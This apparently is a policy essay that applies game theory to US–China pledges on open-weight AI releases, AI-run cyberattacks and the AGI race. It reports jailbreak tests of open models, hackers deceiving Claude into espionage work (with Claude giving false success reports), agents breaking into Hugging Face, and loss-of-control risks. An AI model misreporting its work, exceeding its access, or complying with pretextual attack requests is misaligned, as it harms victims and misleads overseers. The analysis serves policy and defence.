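A pledge to withhold weights makes sense only if releasing them does enough harm. If a release lowered each country's payoff by 1 instead of 4, mutual release would be worth 11 to each side, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, and a ban would hurt both. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related argument in July 2026, according to CBS News. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

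Governments should find it easier to keep a pledge about biological weapons than one about hacking tools, because a contagious pathogen would also threaten the country whose model helped to make it. Criminals can aim cyberattacks away from home, however, and some Russian-speaking ransomware gangs have programmed their software to skip computers set to Russian.

### Easy to see, impossible to undo

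Nobody can break a release pledge in secret, because a company must tell people a model exists to gain users. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can then test a published model without trusting its developer. In the compliance condition, d is 1, and with the payoffs above, mutual restraint can last if each government's weight on the future is at least one third.

Violations could still be ambiguous. A company might publish a model that passes every test but becomes dangerous after further training, or a government might let a model's weights leak and blame thieves.

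Retaliation also can't recall a published model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model permanently loses the ability to monitor users, withdraw the model or improve its safeguards. Copies spread to private machines, where users can remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Retaliation can discourage the next release, which may be enough for hacking tools, because they become less useful as victims repair their software. It would help little if one release gave terrorists a workable method for making a pathogen.

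The permanence of a release should also make the releasing government more careful. If the harm of 4 recurs every year, but the gain of 5 comes only once because newer models then take over the market, the release's net value is 1 after the first year and −3 after the second. But companies usually decide what to publish, and most of the later harm doesn't fall on them.

### How well guarded are today's open models?

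The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. One test used 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In another test, the model had up to 300 messages to turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack, and it never refused any of the ten tasks. An attacker who asks for the technical work without stating a malicious purpose would therefore meet little resistance.

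GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether its answers were right.

These results are weaker evidence of Chinese carelessness than they may seem. The American models in the safeguard tests were all closed, and CAISI ran them with their developers' filters on. Nobody can impose such filters on a model that people run themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the difference between countries from the difference between open and closed models. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's own refusal training in place, so the results understate how much help a determined user could get.

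There is less evidence on American open-weight models. OpenAI released a family of them, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that this version still fell short of the level it classes as high risk. It also argued that the release would add little to what existing open models, several of them Chinese, could already do in biology. If protection is only as strong as its weakest point, that is a reasonable argument for any single release. But every developer can make the same argument about other developers' models, so each release can be used to justify the next.

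The harm an unguarded model can do depends on its capability, which testers often express as the time since a closed model first performed as well. For its short cyber tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 problems, from beginner to expert level. Its longer test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks from five fields to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability.

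| Open-weight models | Evaluator and test | Estimated lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | AISI, cyber | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated break-in | just under 7 months |

On cyber tasks the gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, but a lag of months can still mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched models that came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

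A later Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had partly caught up by July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated break-in on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In the Chrome test, it took full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-protected company.

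Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks run by the security company Irregular and refused none of them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's own test, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated the lag at around four months.

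Criminals have already used open models. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But defenders use open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude models had misclassified its work as an attack.

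### Second thoughts in China

Wei (2026) uses that episode to argue for openness in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, saying that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries should cooperate on the risks. The headline says a Chinese model stopped the attack, but CBS News says only that open models helped with the investigation.

Others in China sound more worried. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the technology company Tencent, said in November 2026 that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a point where it could do real harm. Loke and Casper report that China's internet regulator urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered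 by open-weight models* that, by July 2026, analysts were warning that Beijing might soon change its rules.

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would cover the weights of models that are trained on data Beijing considers important and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. A ministry spokesperson cited the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) also reports a threshold based on computing power and says that consultation ran until 15 November. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises easier licensing for other open-source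 exports, so it might slow the release of the largest models without ending it.

Companies acted before the rules became final. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of a model's training was a good compromise but "not perfect".

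China took these steps without asking for anything in return, as expected in a harmony game. But Beijing may also want to keep valuable technology from its rivals. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay. Limits on who can download the same models inside China would be a better sign of concern about criminals, since an export rule doesn't address misuse at home.

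### What can rivals safely teach each other?

Each side has more reason to adopt safeguards if they cost less. In the weakest-link example, if American advice cut the cost for both sides from 2 to 1, C would rise to 9 and S to 3, and the confidence threshold would fall from one third to one sixth. Washington would benefit from giving the advice because the same criminals threaten both countries.

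Sharing safety research is difficult because some of it also helps to build more capable models. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen shows a developer what such a model would need to know. Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They considered verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation.

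By those criteria, the two sides could exchange the general design of a test, including how testers score refusals and how hard they try to get round them, while keeping the most dangerous questions secret. Chan also suggests sharing limited information about attempted misuse, such as suspicious prompts and patterns of behaviour. Sharing this would reveal little about how to build a better model, though it might show what a developer can detect.

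The US government faced a similar choice over the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. He could explain why the locks were useful without revealing how to build or defeat one.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either percentage that precisely, but the example shows that a small gain in a rival's capability need not rule out an exchange.

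### Exchange or constraint?

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would compare threats and methods. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Through talks, each side could still learn how well the other understands a risk, and become less likely to assume that its rival is ignoring safety altogether.

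MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want an exchange without bargaining. They would leave out export controls and would not press China to restrict its open models, since Beijing would see that as a way of holding back its companies. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as seeking agreements that go further and place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Like them, McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks.

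Some evidence suggests that exchange is feasible. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, but they finished the analysis before Trump revoked one of the main American texts. Unofficial talks have also continued despite bad relations. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have met twelve times since 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), although the article says such research rarely reaches policymakers.

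Exchange should be enough where a country already gains from adopting safeguards, or where the two sides mainly need confidence in each other. It helps less with open-weight models that have strong hacking skills. Better tests might persuade Beijing that more of the harm falls on China than it had thought, which would lower T. But if T stayed above C, even a government that fully understood the danger would be tempted to allow their release. McGuire is right that only some form of reciprocal limit addresses that temptation.

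But China would accept his limits only if they left it better off than no deal. In the release game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual release is worth 8. If an agreement also slowed China's efforts to catch up, and this lowered its payoff for restraint from 10 to 7, Beijing would refuse to sign. Washington could offer chips in return, but Sheehan and the Brookings paper reject that trade, and McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, which would also rule it out.

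A limit on releasing weights would be easier to accept than one on developing models, since a company could still build a model and sell guarded access to it. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group that could later draft shared standards for high-risk open models. Both governments could test each model against such a standard as soon as it came out. But to stop a dangerous release, they would have to test the model before publication, when only the developer has the weights. The United States would also have to apply the standard to its own companies, and its policy so far has been to encourage them to publish their weights.

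## Would a promise not to use AI for certain cyberattacks hold?

The United States and China both want to stop criminals from hacking with AI, but each government also hacks the other. Two pledges could limit that hacking. Under an infrastructure pledge, neither would let AI run attacks in peacetime on the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. Under a commercial pledge, neither would use AI to steal business secrets for its own companies.

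The US and China each have little reason to black out the other's cities in peacetime, but more reason to get into the other's power grid secretly and keep that access for a war. A pledge that banned only attacks would be easy to keep, but it would leave the hidden access in place. Banning access as well would do more good, but both sides would be tempted to cheat.

Suppose each side gets C = 10 if neither has access. Secret access is worth 5 a year to the intruder and costs 2 a year in staff and equipment, for a net gain of 3. The victim loses 5 because its rival could cut off its power in a crisis. Then T = 13, R = 8 and S = 5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Under the compliance condition, a patient government (δ = 0.9) keeps the pledge if the chance of detection is at least 17% a year. A less patient one (δ = 0.6) keeps it only if detection is certain.

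A detection chance of 17% can be hard to reach because the victim has to notice the intrusion and then work out who was behind it, a task known as attribution. If it has a 50% chance of noticing an intrusion in a given year and a 30% chance of tracing what it notices, the detection chance d is only 15%. American and British agencies warned in April 2026 that Chinese state hackers hide their identity behind networks of hijacked routers and cameras (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*). FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by an American security company, says investigators never find a "smoking gun". They gather smaller clues, such as working hours, language settings and choice of targets, and a careful attacker can fake some of these.

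Delay also helps the intruder. With these payoffs, even the patient government does better by cheating if it expects retaliation to take five years. In August 2026 US authorities seized websites belonging to QTFY, a hacking group that they say worked through a Chinese front company. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that the group had been active since 2018 and that the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019. Washington thus knew something about the operation for about seven years before it acted publicly. A government may prefer to watch an intruder quietly and learn more, but this also postpones the punishment.

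The US and Chinese governments have unequal incentives to steal commercial secrets. In 2015 President Barack Obama said that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain", in remarks published by the USC US-China Institute. If he was right, Washington gains nothing by breaking a pledge against such theft, and Beijing has no reason to fear that Washington will start stealing in return. Washington therefore needs another way to punish Chinese violations, such as the sanctions it threatened in 2015.

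### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for the benefit of their own companies, or "knowingly support" others who did. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), they also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to set up a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year, with its own hotline. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) affirms that states "should not" support the misappropriation of trade secrets, without limiting this to hacking.

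The agreement included no inspections or penalties, and it did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the US government had disclosed the theft of about 22 million people's records from the federal personnel office. US officials linked the hackers to China, but the agreement would not have forbidden the theft.

Stanford APARC's *Xi Jinping's Visit to Washington* says the two presidents also committed to leave critical infrastructure alone in peacetime. But the White House text only welcomes a July 2015 UN expert report, which proposed a voluntary norm against damaging such infrastructure.

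Washington had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against officials of any state. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and that August officials were debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune (2015). Xi sent his top security official to Washington for talks, and the administration put the sanctions aside before his state visit (Hackett, 2015).

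The compliance condition shows why such a threat might work. Suppose theft was worth 2 a year to China, and China would lose only 0.5 a year from the pledge's collapse alone. At δ = 0.9, China would keep its word only if the chance of detection was at least 44%. If sanctions added 4 a year to that loss, the required chance would fall to 5%.

Successful break-ins by groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye counted 262 such break-ins by 72 groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, and 182 of the break-ins hit networks in the United States. Security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

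But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Another drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. The criminal charges of May 2014 could explain the start of the decline. So could Xi's campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain, which would have affected army hackers who stole for companies on the side. China also reorganised its military hacking units, but it created their new command only at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline.

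The hackers may also have become harder to detect. MIT Technology Review reported that many observers thought the groups had cut back on the conspicuous activity that gave them away. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thought China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. Some groups changed targets instead. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab described a flurry of new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, and said one group had apparently stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to diplomats in the former Soviet Union (Gadgets 360 (2016)).

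These explanations are hard to tell apart because FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, mostly among its own customers. A 90% fall in detected break-ins could mean that hackers cut their operations by 90%, or that they halved them and became five times harder to spot.

The pledge banned theft only if the purpose was commercial, which made violations even harder to prove. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. The software could help a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese military, and FireEye noted that nobody can tell which of them the theft was meant to help without knowing who ends up using the data.

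By late 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking the pledge. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said so publicly that November, and the US Trade Representative reported the same month that the theft had continued. In December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking dozens of companies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their campaign violated the 2015 commitment, but China denied it.

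The pledge may have reinforced a decline that American pressure had started, but the threat behind it did not last. Prosecutors could charge hackers in China but could seldom arrest them. The tariffs that President Donald Trump imposed in 2018, partly over stolen technology, hurt China whether or not it went back to honouring the pledge, so they gave it no reason to do so. The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials believe in hindsight that the deal put American companies at a disadvantage.

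Reciprocity works badly when one side can't see what the other is doing, even if both know exactly what they promised. In 2016 the US government had no way to tell whether China was holding back or hiding its hacking, so it could not reward restraint or punish cheating. Chinese officials had a similar problem, because they had only Obama's word that American spies stole nothing for American companies.

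### Access to the power grid

In May 2023 Microsoft announced that a Chinese state hacking group, which it named Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure. US agencies said the following February that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water companies. The hackers stayed in one small Massachusetts utility for ten months in 2023, according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*. In the same article, Kristina Walter of the NSA says the hackers wanted to stay hidden for a very long time and "really failed".

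That verdict, from July 2025, now looks premature. The security company Dragos reported in February 2026 that a group it considers closely linked to Volt Typhoon kept breaking into American electric, oil and gas companies through 2025. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, quoted on SoylentNews, said that "nothing that they were taking was useful for intellectual property" and thought the access was useful only for disruption. In October 2026 researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, described a relay network that Volt Typhoon had begun building before the FBI broke up an earlier one in December 2023 (Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026)). The researchers had notified hundreds of victims but warned that their findings were not "a complete census", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black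 Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

No blackout is publicly known to have followed from any of this. The group's record fits the distinction between attack and access, since China appears to have acquired the means to do damage years ago and refrained from using them.

Beijing denies that it controls Volt Typhoon, and Chinese government agencies have called the affair an American invention. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. If the Americans were right, exposure also helps Beijing, because a government that wants to deter its rival gains something when the rival learns that its power could be cut. Detection is therefore less of a punishment than the compliance condition assumes.

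China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had spent years penetrating the Xi'an centre that keeps China's official time, which finance, power and transport rely on. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and the surrounding province's infrastructure. In December 2024 China's national computer emergency centre said that American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology companies. Obama had said that the United States does not do this. Outsiders can check little of the evidence for these claims, but the United States clearly sees some value in this kind of access. The New York Times reported in 2019 that US forces had placed software in Russia's power grid as a warning to Moscow, although Trump denied it.

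### How AI changes the sums

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported what it called the first large espionage campaign run mostly by AI. Two months earlier it had caught hackers using its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work while people made a few decisions in each operation. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude also produced some false reports of success, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little to verify its account.

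When attacks take fewer resources, each side gains more from cheating. The threat of retaliation also weakens, because both sides lose less when both cheat. If AI halves the cost of access in the infrastructure example from 2 to 1, T rises from 13 to 14 and R from 8 to 9. The pledge then holds only if cheating is much more likely to be detected. But if AI also makes intrusions more dangerous to the victim, mutual cheating becomes worse and the required chance of detection falls again.

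| Infrastructure pledge, δ = 0.9 | T−C | C−R | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hackers | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| AI halves the cost of access | 4 | 1 | 44% |
| AI halves the cost, and the victim's loss rises from 5 to 7 | 4 | 3 | 15% |
| Human hackers, 10% false alarms a year | 3 | 2 | 42% |
| AI halves the cost, 10% false alarms a year | 4 | 1 | 94% |

AI could raise or lower the actual chance of detection, since defenders can use it to search their networks for intruders and intruders can use it to hide. According to *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, Google found a China-linked group running AI tools inside its victims' networks, which reduced the traffic that might have exposed it. Even if intrusions become easier to notice, they may become harder to attribute, because spies and criminals who use the same model will leave similar traces.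 If the chance of noticing an intrusion rose from 50% to 80% while the chance of then attributing it fell from 30% to 15%, d would fall from 15% to 12%.

A government that broke the promise could expose itself by attacking too many targets. AI lets a few people attack many targets at once, and each target is another chance to be caught. If each of thirty targets had an independent 5% chance of exposing the campaign, the overall chance of exposure would be about 79%.

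Anthropic could spot the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its servers. If an intelligence agency ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would not see how it was used. Defences that keep intruders out are more dependable than detection, because they make cheating harder and so reduce the gain from it (T−C), even if nobody ever identifies an attacker.

Autonomous agents add a risk of false alarms, because a victim can easily mistake a stray agent, like those that broke into Hugging Face, for a deliberate attack. In the table, false alarms mean a 10% chance each year that one side mistakes a stray agent for a violation and abandons the pledge for good. With both false alarms and cheap attacks, the pledge holds only if detection is almost certain.

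A government caught breaking the pledge can also blame its software. If the pledge excuses accidents, every cheat will claim one, but if it doesn't, a single company's honest mistake could end it. The 2015 pledge had a similar gap, because it covered only theft that a government conducted or "knowingly" supported. FireEye found that Chinese hacking involved contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers, with varying degrees of state direction. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House in April 2026 accused Chinese actors of copying American AI systems on an industrial scale by distillation (training a model on another model's answers), but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. An AI pledge on commercial secrets would have to specify whether distillation counts as theft and what a government must do about companies that practise it.

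### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Unnamed sources cited in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) said Washington planned to make AI-directed cyberattacks its main AI topic for Xi's visit in September 2026. The American proposal reportedly asked AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help stop attacks from spreading. Before the summit, Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for uncontrollable agents and for cyber and biological threats from non-state actors (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*).

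The summit's agreements would not restrict hacking by either state. The summit produced the AI incident channel and a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The November understanding that humans should take part in military decisions would not stop an AI-run cyberattack that an officer had approved. Neither government is known to have offered to limit its own operations. A month after the summit, US and allied agencies accused another Chinese company of supporting intrusions around the world. An American official said that hackers tied to Beijing aimed to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

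### Protecting fewer targets

A pledge that covers all critical infrastructure would require both militaries to give up something they value, but a narrower one could cover few of the targets that tempt them. Suppose the two sides promised only not to disrupt hospitals. Shutting down a hospital does little for an army and would bring worldwide condemnation, so the attacker might gain only 0.2 while the victim loses 4. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but it would stop being one if the disgrace of being caught reduced the attacker's payoff by even slightly more than 0.2 on average.

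Nuclear command systems are different because access to them could be very valuable in a war. But a government that found an intruder there might think a first strike was coming, and an accidental nuclear war would hurt the intruder too. If each intrusion lowers both sides' payoffs by 4 because of this risk, and also raises the intruder's payoff by 3 and lowers the victim's by another 2, then C = 10, T = 9, S = 4 and R = 3, which makes it a harmony game.

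| What the pledge forbids | T−C | C−R | Detection needed, δ = 0.9 | Detection needed, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to any critical infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 17% | 100% |
| Disrupting hospitals | 0.2 | 3.8 | under 1% | 4% |
| Access to nuclear command systems | −1 | 7 | none | none |

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed something like the nuclear version in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). The case for it depends on both governments fearing an accidental war more than they want the access. If the access were worth 5 instead of 3, T would rise to 11 and breaking the promise would be tempting again, although a 2% chance of detection would then be enough to deter a patient government. Deciding which systems the promise covers is harder, because some satellites and radio links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and neither side wants to give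 the other a list of its most important systems.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable promise in their 1972 arms treaties not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. Blinding a satellite would have gained little in peacetime and caused great alarm. In 1975, bright infrared light from Soviet territory hit the sensors of American satellites, and press reports suggested the Soviet Union was testing a laser weapon on them. American analysts traced the light to fires along gas pipelines, and the promise survived. Washington had time to investigate and satellite records of where the light came from, but the victim of a stray AI agent may have neither the time nor comparable records.

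Hospitals are easier to list than command systems because their locations are public. But the pledge would have to forbid only disrupting their systems, not entering them. Hospitals were among QTFY's targets, and medical records are useful to spies, so a ban on entry would bring back much of the temptation to cheat. Criminals also attack hospitals for ransom, so a government could pass off its own attack as theirs.

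Narrow pledges protect less, and they may imply that attacks on anything left off the list are allowed. If a pledge covered hospitals but not power stations, an attacker could still cut off the electricity that hospitals run on without breaking it.

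## Is the race to build the most capable AI a prisoner's dilemma?

The two governments can promise to leave hospitals alone and still build whatever AI they like. A promise to build AI more slowly would be harder to keep, because the side that broke it might gain a lead the other could never close. Critics of a halt therefore tend to treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. But the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize for winning outweighs the harm that rushing might cause, and theorists disagree about both.

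### A prize and a shared harm

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the choice using four quantities. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops it at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from safety. Exactly one country succeeds and gets a prize, A, while the other gets B by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, H, which covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

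Restraint here means keeping to the baseline pace, so the expected payoffs are:

- both restrain: C = (A + B)/2
- accelerate alone: T = (1−x)A + xB − H
- both accelerate: R = (A + B)/2 − H
- restrain alone: S = xA + (1−x)B − H

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by r = (0.5−x)(A−B) but also brings on the harm, H. Its gain from cheating, T−C, is therefore r−H. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if r is larger than H and a stag hunt if r is smaller.

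The RAND report gives no values, so this example uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Then r = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Shared harm | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| H = 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |

With a harm of 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other side does. With a harm of 2, a government that expects restraint does better by 0.4 if it also restrains itself, but one that expects acceleration does better by 1.6 if it also accelerates. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the government is more than 80% confident that the other side will restrain itself. This threshold is r/H, the gain from accelerating divided by the harm, and it falls to 50% only when the harm is twice the gain. A government that sees the harm as only slightly larger than the gain is therefore still very likely to race.

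A promise would provide little of that confidence. T exceeds R by r in both rows, so even a government that plans to accelerate wants the other to hold back, and Aumann's objection to such promises applies. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that even if both governments feared the harm, they would still need ways to check each other's pace.

The model's weakest assumption is that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country can join in without adding to the harm once its rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and if it is, the game can change. Suppose a second racer adds another 2 to the harm. In the bottom row, R falls from 4 to 2, which is less than S, and the stag hunt becomes a harmony game. In the top row, R falls from 5 to 3, also less than S, so each country would accelerate only if it expected the other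 to hold back, as in a game of chicken.

RAND's assumption is about right if the first AGI determines everything that follows, because what the loser was doing at the time would then hardly matter. Still, with two hurried projects, either one could cause an accident.

### If AGI could arrive in any year

In a repeated version of the RAND model, the countries choose their pace each round until AGI arrives and ends the game. Under a strategy called grim trigger, if one country accelerates, the other responds by accelerating in every later round. But AGI might arrive before the other country can respond, leaving no round in which to punish the first.

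The effect is easiest to see if we ignore what each country earns from AI before AGI arrives. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year. If the other side reacts after one year, a country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that year, so restraint is stable as long as H is larger than qr. With r = 1.6 and H = 1, which made the single-round race a prisoner's dilemma, restraint holds unless q is above 62.5%. If the other side takes three years to react, restraint fails once q is above about 28%.

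So the same two governments, with the same fears, could restrain themselves while AGI seems distant and start racing when it seems close. The model keeps the chance q fixed, but most people expect it to rise as AI improves. Each side would then know that restraint would get harder, which would give it a reason to prepare early.

Earnings during the race can make restraint easier or harder. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when steady development earns more each round than acceleration does, but they offer no evidence that steady development earns more. A company that releases a better model sooner usually earns more, at least until its rivals speed up too.

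### Would winning be worth it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify an American race also undermine the case for it. They accept, as advocates of a race do, that artificial superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

If these assumptions are true, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres to stop it. Washington could avoid that danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. In the last case, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. A system able to overpower any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost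 control. To get so far ahead of every other system, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, on the reading of their table that fits their text. The confidence threshold is then 1/(1+8), or about 11%, so a government should hold back even if it strongly suspects that its rival will race.

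Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the US government is 90% sure that it could control superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting a 20% risk, so the government builds. It would wait only if it were at least 90% confident of China's restraint.

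The threshold rises from 11% to 90% because winning alone is nearly worthless in the first example and succeeds nine times in ten in the second. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they cannot say which example is more realistic. Decision-makers may also find their argument about concentrated power less persuasive. A leader who expects to control the system might not count that power as a loss, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to protect.

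In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also derive a stag hunt, but they start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise one payoff at a time.

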